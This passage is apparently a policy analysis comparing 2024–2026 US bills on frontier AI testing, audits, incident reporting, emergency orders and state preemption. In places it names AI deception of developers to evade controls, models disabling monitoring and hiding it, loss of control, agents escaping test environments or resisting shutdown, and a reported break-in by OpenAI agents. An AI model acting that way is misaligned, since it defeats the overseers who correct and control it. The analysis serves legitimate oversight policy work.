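A report on a new model would have to describe the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The developer could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security, but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. The maximum penalty for most violations would again be $1 million per day. Failing to register would cost $10,000 per day.

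The lowest tier has no revenue threshold, so it would include a new company with no sales. In the June draft, a developer with less than $50 million in annual revenue had no duties, however powerful its model. The FRONTIER Act only partly closes that gap. A company must pass both financial tests to reach a higher tier, so one that had spent $5 billion on AI and earned nothing would still not need a framework or an audit, even if it were using a very powerful model internally.

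The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, as MIRI's earlier warning implies, but only Congress could lower it.

### Two audits

In the June draft, the same auditor would judge whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act mostly separates these jobs.

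Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to judge whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would describe any "material deviations" from the framework. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

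A very large developer would also need an IVO to assess whether its framework, management and safeguards were adequate. The assessment would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not delay bad news.

The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to give its opinion of that plan. The developer would send the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. It would have to publish a redacted version of the report but not the opinion, so the public might learn of a serious weakness but not whether the auditor thought the company's remedy would work.

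If an IVO changed its conclusion about a model between regular reports, for example because new evidence showed that the model was no longer acceptable, it would have to tell the Under Secretary within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

The FRONTIER Act's largest weakness is that it sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO. Very large developers would need an IVO only after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a new client, and they would then have up to a year to hire it. This fixes a flaw in the June draft, which would have required developers to hire licensed auditors even if none existed. But although the Under Secretary must write licensing rules within 180 days, he or she could then reject every applicant, either from hostility to the law or because none met the standard.

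The standard is demanding. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. An auditor can find problems and recommend solutions, but it cannot ensure that a company adopts them. Another provision addresses this by letting an IVO keep its licence if it identified a weakness and the developer ignored its advice.

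### Incident reports

All frontier developers would have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

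The last item sensibly excludes tests designed to provoke deception, since developers should not have to file a report each time a safety test works. But if a model disabled its monitoring during ordinary use and hid what it had done, the developer might have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, down from 15 days after discovery in the June draft. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The June draft also counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as an incident. The FRONTIER Act drops this, so a company that found a way past its main safeguard against weapons advice might not have to report the flaw until somebody exploited it.

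Employees and other members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. But the FRONTIER Act omits the June draft's whistleblower protections, which would have entitled employees punished for reporting a violation to reinstatement with double back pay. The sponsors may have meant to put those protections in another bill. Without them, an engineer who reported a loss of control would have to rely on confidentiality to avoid retaliation.

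The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but would have no power to subpoena documents or question staff. The Under Secretary could order an IVO to investigate a very large developer, but the government might know only what a smaller developer chose to include in its reports.

### The emergency order

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's release, its development or its use inside the company. It could also be partial, for example blocking access only for some customers or only until the developer adds a safeguard.

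The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the June draft did, but adds cyber weapons. The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. As under the Romney bill, a developer therefore could not excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous one.

The bill leaves the meaning of "imminent" unclear. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. If a model can already help an amateur make a nerve agent, that risk is arguably present as soon as the model exists, even if nobody is planning an attack. A court might require a more urgent threat, but the Secretary would have a decent argument from the text for acting early.

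The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a finished technical assessment. The developer must get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must also apply them to the model before issuing the final order.

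If the Secretary serves a provisional order without notice on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, but must show the company the evidence and prove that the evidence is adequate. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began. If the Secretary issues a final order that day, it lasts until 14 July, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

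The company generally could not challenge the provisional order in court until there was a final order, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. It could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. After the final order, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary, unlawful or an abuse of discretion, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

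This is a lot of power to give a political appointee, though the bill limits it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. Each order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it when those conditions are met or the imminent risk is gone. Congress must get a copy within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions if necessary.

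Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could also face up to ten years in prison. Orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not avoid an order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Open-source releases would still be a problem, because an order would not bind people who had already downloaded the weights and had no dealings with the developer.

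Section 8 would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not rely on export controls alone, as it did against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, if that risk were a substantial part of its reason for the restriction. It could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

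This may be the bill's most attractive provision for developers. A company facing a section 8 order would get written reasons, a deadline and review by a judge, whereas in 2026 companies depended mainly on having the right contact at the White House.

### The four powers

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering all four powers than the other bills discussed so far, but it gives some of the work to private auditors and does not grant every power in full.

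The FRONTIER Act does not let the government require a test of its own. An IVO could probably test a very large developer's model, since it can demand access to "systems" and anything else it reasonably needs. The Under Secretary could order such an assessment, but the developer would not have to wait for the results before releasing the model, so this is weaker than pre-deployment testing.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and prosecutors could sue a large developer whose framework did not meet them. An IVO would also judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate in practice. The developer could refuse to change a framework that the IVO considered inadequate, as long as it met the legal minimum.

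The bill is strongest on compliance. In the earlier example, managers cut two weeks of promised outside testing to four days. If their company were a large developer, an auditor could see the records and interview the testers, and the government could seek a fine for the broken promise. Neither CAISI under the codification bills nor the Energy Department under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could do that.

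The managers might be able to avoid this, however. A developer can change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish a justification. Unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements prevented it, the managers could amend the framework to promise four days, release the model the next morning, and publish the justification a month later. Requiring notice before a change takes effect would largely solve this.

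The Secretary could stop a release only in an emergency. If tests showed that a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon capable of killing more than 50 people, the Secretary could forbid its release or restrict its use inside the company. The Romney bill would have required the developer to test for this capability and report the results before release. The FRONTIER Act would depend more on somebody bringing the evidence to the Secretary. An IVO would have to do so within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only very large developers would need an IVO.

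### Can paid auditors be independent?

The developer would choose its auditor and could later switch to another, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Having few potential clients strengthens that incentive. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would need audits under the June draft. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO only above a higher financial threshold, so an IVO that lost one client might lose a large part of its market.

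Under the bill, an IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and would have to disclose its funding sources. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, and would have to revoke its licence if it lost its independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent.

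These are good rules, but developers would still pay their auditors directly. A simple alternative is for the government to assign auditors and collect their fees from developers. This would add some bureaucracy, but that seems worthwhile because an auditor's job is to tell a very rich client when its product might kill people.

The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But an auditor that was merely careless would have little to fear from lawsuits by victims, so its main incentive to be careful would have to be the threat of losing its licence.

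Capacity is the other worry. Under the June draft, an institute with about $15 million in 2026 would have had to write licensing rules, examine auditors and review their reports while it kept testing models. The draft's $100 million a year was a substantial response to that problem. The FRONTIER Act moved these duties from CAISI to a new office but did not include the money, so Congress would have to fund the office separately or risk reports going unread because staff lacked time.

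### State laws

The dispute over the June draft was mostly about preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The draft would have blocked state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, including laws already in force. It would not have blocked general laws or state rules on how people use or deploy AI.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, even though Trahan is a Democrat. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of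 advanced AI. That criticism was fair, because the draft gave nobody the power to stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act narrows preemption to outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. They could still protect children, regulate the use of AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws to AI companies.

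It is unclear whether "new" would spare existing state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office suggests it would not, because it gives California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The summary defends the clause by saying it "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", meaning states would lose power only over subjects the federal law covers.

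That description fits the finished system but not its first years. Preemption would begin on enactment, while developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and arrange a compliance audit. Incident reporting could not begin until the Under Secretary set up a way to receive reports, which could take 180 days. And if the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, states still could not require a similar outside review. Delaying preemption on each subject until the federal duty takes effect would meet this objection and keep a national standard.

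The freeze in July's FRONTIER Act has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia criticized three-year preemption, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies with more force to the FRONTIER Act. The act would block the core of a bill he plans to bring back in Utah, which would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents.

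The case for one national rule is also reasonable. At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state requirements and definitions make compliance harder, especially for small companies. His concern matters less here than in most of AI policy, because the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and can afford lawyers in every state. The better argument is that three separate incident forms, audits and sets of definitions might take safety staff away from safety work.

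In exchange, state attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and audits, and could sue developers for violating the federal law. Enforcement would therefore not depend entirely on an administration that might prefer not to enforce the law. But states could enforce only the duties Congress had written.

### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in force. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

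The change would remove the states' strongest objection, but the industry would lose much of what it wanted from the bill, since California could still require more than federal law does. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, proposed a different compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections, so that states would have less reason to go further.

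A floor would need a clear test of which laws are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would apply that test, and the answer could decide many cases. For example, a state might require an audit every three months but let the company keep the whole report secret. That law would be stricter than the federal one on frequency but weaker on disclosure, and a developer could challenge it in court for years.

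The rewrite would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues. It would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI with little human work. These rules would be useful because a model that speeds up the development of its successors might create dangers faster than a six-month audit cycle could catch them.

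Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She could probably pass the bill without him in a House with a Democratic majority, but losing his support would make it harder to pass in the Senate, where Democrats will still need Republican votes. President Trump would also have to sign it. In February his administration told Utah's Senate that Fiefia's much milder bill was "unfixable", and in March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

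## The American AI Security Act and other plans for mandatory government review

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act would make developers wait for outside testing before releasing a model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would test each covered model.

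Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee for the NSA, which may explain his choice of tester. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called Trump's June executive order on voluntary early access to models a step in the right direction but said it "lacks real teeth". He also cited Anthropic's handling of Mythos as evidence that good companies will cooperate with the government, but said nobody could rely on every company to do so.

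As of 17 November, the bill was before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence, according to MeriTalk. It will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What the NSA would review

The Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other designated officials. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* gives the threshold for a covered model or the penalty for skipping the review. Those details would largely determine how many companies the law affects and how seriously they take it.

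A developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. New Jersey 101.5 describes this as "full access", which may or may not include the model weights. The developer would have to do this before first releasing a model and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Companies update their models often, so the definition of "substantially modified" matters. If small updates didn't count, a company could release a harmless model and then add dangerous abilities through a series of them without another review.

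The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons, which the Romney bill covered, though the reporters may have shortened the list. The accounts also don't mention loss of control, so a model that was good at deceiving its operators might pass unless the deception came up in a test of its hacking ability.

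### When the recommendations bind

The NSA would have 30 days to complete its evaluation and could extend the deadline once by another 30 days.

The rules would need to clearly define when the 60-day period begins. If the NSA could decide when a submission was complete, as officials could under the Romney bill, it could make the review last much longer than 60 days.

The developer would generally have to carry out any NSA recommendations before deploying the model. Gottheimer said in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that the government should test a model and then tell the company "This is OK" or "Make these changes".

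This works well when there is a reasonable change to make, such as a better filter for questions about nerve agents. It is harder when the dangerous ability is also what customers are paying for. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker exploit them or a programmer fix them. If the NSA recommended removing that ability, the company might have to choose between releasing a much worse product and releasing nothing. MeriTalk mentions no way for a developer to appeal a recommendation it thinks is unreasonable.

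The bill would also permit deployment if the government missed the deadline for its review. This protects companies from agency delays and gives the NSA a strong reason to finish on time. But a model could then be deployed without a completed review because the NSA had too few testers. A president who disliked the law could legally weaken it by understaffing the testing team.

### The four powers

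The American AI Security Act clearly grants the power to require a test. The NSA would examine the model itself, as the Energy Department would under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but under this act developers would generally have to wait for the result.

Neither account of the bill mentions a duty to write a safety framework. The NSA would see the developer's safety tests and deployment plans, which make up a large part of a framework, and could recommend changes to them for the model under review. It would not approve a general plan for the company's future models.

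The NSA could also act on some broken promises. The developer in the earlier example, which cut two weeks of promised outside testing to four days, would have to tell the NSA about its safety tests. The NSA might notice the cut and recommend another ten days, which the developer would generally have to complete. But the NSA would be judging the risk for itself, not enforcing the company's framework, so if it thought four days were enough, the broken promise would have no consequence under this bill.

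Under the bill, if the NSA found that a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, the developer would have to adopt the recommended safeguards before releasing it. This check is stronger than the FRONTIER Act's emergency order in that the NSA would not have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. But the emergency order could also restrict a model that a company uses only internally, which a review tied to release and deployment might miss.

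### Gottheimer's case against relying on private testers

On 17 November, at an event held by Punchbowl News, Gottheimer argued that outside testing organizations can help developers assess their models but cannot replace government reviews. According to MeriTalk, his reasons were that these organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

The argument about clearances is strong for weapons, where checking a model's answers may require classified information. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where private companies employ many of the best experts. The government can also give outsiders clearances, although that takes time.

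Capacity is a less convincing reason, because the government doesn't have much of it either. CAISI is small, and the NSA, though far larger, would need to find people who can test models from several companies within 30 days each. Private testers could do some of that work.

In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee suggested dividing the testing by subject. Testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a third party might be well placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their testing environments. That seems better than using one kind of tester for everything. It would also cover deception and escape, which Gottheimer's bill may leave out.

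In September, Gottheimer and Lawler announced another bill that deals with AI agents, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have NIST develop guidelines for organizations on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), but it would not have the NSA test the agents.

### Senator Warner's two bills

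Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had already proposed mandatory NSA testing in July 2026. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) describes two bills with similar names, only one of which is about frontier models.

The SAFE AI Act would have NIST develop tests for whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Testing would be voluntary, but federal agencies could acquire only models that passed, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. A developer that didn't sell to the government could ignore the tests. Crowell & Moring list the bill under frontier model safety without mentioning the images, which makes it sound like a bill for general safety testing.

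Warner's plan for frontier models is the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061), whose full text is public (Office of Sen. Warner, *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill uses the same tester as Gottheimer and Lawler's bill but leaves the final decision to the company.

| Subject | American AI Security Act | Secure AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which models count | Commerce would write the rules with the NSA and others | A board at NIST would develop tests for dangerous capabilities |
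| What developers provide | Access to the model, and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | The model, its weights and the software needed to run it |
| Time for testing | 30 days, plus one possible extension of 30 | At least 21 days before release |
| The NSA's advice | Generally binding | Voluntary |
| If the NSA runs late | The developer may deploy | Release does not depend on the NSA finishing |

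S. 5061 covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It has no compute threshold. The board would include people chosen by NIST, Commerce, the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, as well as outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The Secretary of Commerce would sponsor board members for Top Secret clearances, which partly addresses Gottheimer's objection to outsiders.

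The board would have no deadline for finishing its tests, but the duty to give the NSA access would begin when the bill became law. Until the tests were finished, developers would have to guess whether their models counted. Since almost any capable model could be modified to do something dangerous, a cautious lawyer would tell them to submit every model.

The NSA would also open a test-bed to operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that make their software. An electricity company's software supplier could find out what a new model does to its systems before criminals could buy access to it. The test-bed is probably the most useful part of the bill, because it can reduce harm even if the model's developer ignores the NSA's advice.

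A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. It would first get seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. Oddly, as worded, the fine counts the days on which the model is available without the NSA's voluntary guidance, so a company that missed the deadline could keep accumulating fines while it waited for the NSA to write that guidance.

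The law firm King & Spalding called the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The bill gives the government the first of the four powers but not the other three. If the NSA found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company could still release the model on day 22.

### Cantwell's framework

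Senator Maria Cantwell published a six-point framework for regulating AI on 7 October 2026. It has no legislative text, and an aide told Roll Call that it could become more than one bill.

NIST would set standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as loss of control and agents that escape secure testing environments. The government and third parties would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents. Continuous testing makes sense because people often discover what a model can do only after using it for a while.

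This is a big change from Cantwell's own bills of 2024 and February 2026. She was still promising "voluntary standards" when she introduced the second one, as quoted by the Office of Sen. Young (2026). Under either bill, a developer could ignore CAISI's advice. Roll Call's account of the framework names NIST instead of CAISI, but CAISI would presumably do much of the work as NIST's specialist in testing AI. Its advice could then become the basis for an audit that a company might fail. The framework suggests Cruz had reason to object in 2024 that NIST's standards could be a step towards regulation.

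The framework does not specify who would decide what happens after a failed test or audit. The aide said that penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the details would be worked out in discussions. Roll Call reports no power to block a release, although "heightened review and oversight" for dangerous systems could become one. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Cantwell also calls for the national laboratories and government experts in cyber security, biodefence and nuclear security to lead the testing, so NIST would probably share the work with them.

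Cantwell did not take part in the Senate leadership's negotiations on a separate bill. Her framework may matter more in January, when she could chair the Commerce Committee again because Democrats won the Senate.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

Only press reports describe the draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed in September 2026. Stan relays a Reuters story whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

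The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. According to Roll Call, Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", a term that could mean private evaluators or something closer to a court. They also had not agreed on how much power the government would have. The talks stalled before the end of September, so the reported terms are best read as ideas the negotiators were willing to consider.

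### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. The early draft is not public, but the law firm Baker Botts summarizes it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). According to the summary, developers would test their own models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

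Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block a model, and show that the model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order first and defend it in court later.

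The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, since the government used export controls to take two of its models offline in 2026, but there are other reasons to support it. A judge is harder to lobby than a president's advisers and can act quickly in an emergency. But Commerce would need good evidence to persuade a judge, and the draft, as Baker Botts describe it, doesn't provide for the government to run its own tests. Commerce might have to rely on evaluators' reports about a model the government had never examined.

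### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill has legislative text and goes much further than the other plans. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would inspect advanced models and decide whether companies could deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

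The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of certain advanced models until the government set up an agency to oversee them. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Crowell & Moring list some of the abilities in the bill's definition of superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. At least one of these abilities already exists, since OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. If any one of them were enough to meet the definition, the permanent ban might cover existing models.

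The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That could limit the damage from a model already in use, but it is not a review before release.

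### Delay

Opponents of mandatory review usually object that it slows companies down. Trump wrote on 14 September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reports. He also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued more mildly that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation.

Gottheimer responded to the general worry by saying that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", New Jersey 101.5 reports. The 60-day limit supports his claim. A company could also run its own final tests during the NSA's review, so the delay might be only a few weeks. That would probably not bankrupt a company that can afford to train a frontier model, and Trump's own order allows for up to 30 days of early access.

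Reviewing updates could cause a more serious problem by delaying safety fixes. If a developer discovered that its model was helping people write attack code, the fix might count as a substantial modification, and the company would have to leave the flawed version in use while the NSA examined the fix. The rules should let developers make urgent safety fixes first and submit them for review afterwards.

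The plans also have different defaults. If the government does nothing, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill lets the model go on sale, while Sanders and Casar's keeps it off the market. Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced development could last for years if a president delayed setting up the new department. People who think the next few models could be catastrophic will prefer Sanders and Casar's rule, and people who mostly fear a slow bureaucracy will prefer Gottheimer and Lawler's.

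### Leaks

Warner's bill requires developers to provide their models' weights. Every extra copy is a risk, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. King & Spalding advise companies to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets", but the bill does not explain how the transfer would work or how companies would take part in a classified review.

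The NSA is used to keeping secrets, which is a good reason to prefer it to a small civilian office. But S. 5061 would also let infrastructure operators, software suppliers, researchers and other agencies use the test-bed. The bill calls for a "secure environment" and limits what researchers may publish, which helps. Letting these users query a model but not copy it would be safer still, and the bill should require that.

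Giving models to the NSA poses a less obvious problem, because the agency breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. If an unreleased model found a serious flaw in widely used software, the NSA might want to keep the flaw secret and use it. Warner's bill would order a review of how the government decides whether to disclose such flaws, with a focus on AI. The review would be a start, but it would not require the NSA to disclose any flaws.

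### Political use of a veto

A government that can block dangerous models might also block a model because the president dislikes the company. In August 2026 Warner and four other Senate Democrats demanded answers about the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) calls "haphazard." They also complained that the administration's standards for judging a national security risk were opaque.

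This is a reason to be careful about giving the executive branch more power, but those events happened without any of these bills. A statute could help by limiting the grounds for a decision, requiring the government to give its reasons, and letting a court review them.

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill partly does the first of these, because the NSA would look only for particular dangers and have a deadline. But the NSA's director answers to the president, and the agency might classify its reasons. If it told one company to make ten changes and a rival to make two, outsiders could not tell whether the first company had a more dangerous model or was just less popular. Anthropic's draft deals with this problem best, since a judge would see the evidence before the government could act. But a dangerous model might stay in use while the lawyers argued.

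A new review process would also do little to prevent abuse if officials could bypass it, for example by using export controls against a model that had passed the NSA's tests. Anthropic's draft would prevent this by barring other agencies from suspending models, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for decisions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Gottheimer and Lawler could add a similar rule to their bill, with an exception for dangers that the NSA's review was not designed to find.

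## The bills compared: who could test, review plans, judge compliance and stop a release

Members of Congress have introduced nine main bills on federal testing of frontier models since 2024. The table shows who would hold each of the four powers under each bill and how far the bill had advanced by 4 December 2026.

| Bill | Require a test | Review the safety framework | Judge compliance | Stop a release | Threshold | Penalty | Furthest stage |
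|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 (S. 4178) | None | None | None | None | None | None | Senate calendar, 18 December 2024 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | None | None | None | None | None | None | House committee approval, 11 September 2024 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Commerce review office, but the developer runs the test | None | Review office, for federal rules only | Under Secretary who heads the office | 10^26 operations | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a prohibited model | Introduction, 19 December 2024 |
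| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | None | No body named; covers only the duty to cooperate | None, if the developer cooperates | 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | Referral to committee, 29 September 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952) | None | None | None | None | None | None | Introduction, 26 February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | None | None | None | None | CAISI would define it | None | House committee approval, 25 June 2026 |
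| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed auditor, for the largest developers | Commerce sets a minimum; licensed auditor judges adequacy | Outside auditor reports; a court rules | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | 10^26 operations, with extra duties for richer companies | Up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Referral to two committees, 23 July 2026 |
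| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | NSA | None | None | None | Dangerous capabilities | At least $100,000 a day | Introduction, 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | None, though the NSA sees deployment plans | None | NSA, until the developer adopts its recommendations | Commerce would set it | Not in published summaries | Referral to two committees, November 2026 |

The four bills that would make the institute permanent grant no powers. The other five do, but none of them would both keep the institute and give it power over a company. The Great American AI Act draft came closest, by having CAISI license auditors.

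### A model that fails its developer's own test

Imagine that a developer with $6 billion in annual revenue has trained a new general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 operations. On 1 June, the developer's own tests show that the model gives more help with a biological weapon than the company's published framework allows, but managers still plan to release it on 21 June. For each bill, assume that it became law two years earlier and that the offices, rules and auditors it calls for are in place.

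Without any of the bills, Commerce officials might be able to stop the release with export controls, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but they would first have to hear about the test.

Under the four codification bills, the company could ignore every letter from the institute and release on 21 June. The institute's staff could read the framework on the company's website, but they would learn of the failed test only if the company or an employee told them. H.R. 9363 is slightly better than the other three because a director who found out could report the failed test directly to the National Security Council.

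**The AI Risk Evaluation Act.** The Secretary of Energy could demand the weights, code and training data on 1 June. If the company handed everything over on 10 June, it could release the model on 21 June even if the department's scientists had barely started testing. If it refused and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $1 million a day, or about 6% of its daily revenue of about $16.4 million. That is a substantial fine, but some managers would pay it to release before a competitor.

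The **Secure AI Development Act** would require the company to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. If the company gave access on 1 June, it would have to wait until 22 June to release, one day later than planned. The NSA could advise against the release, but the company could ignore the advice. The minimum fine for withholding access would be only about 0.6% of the company's daily revenue.

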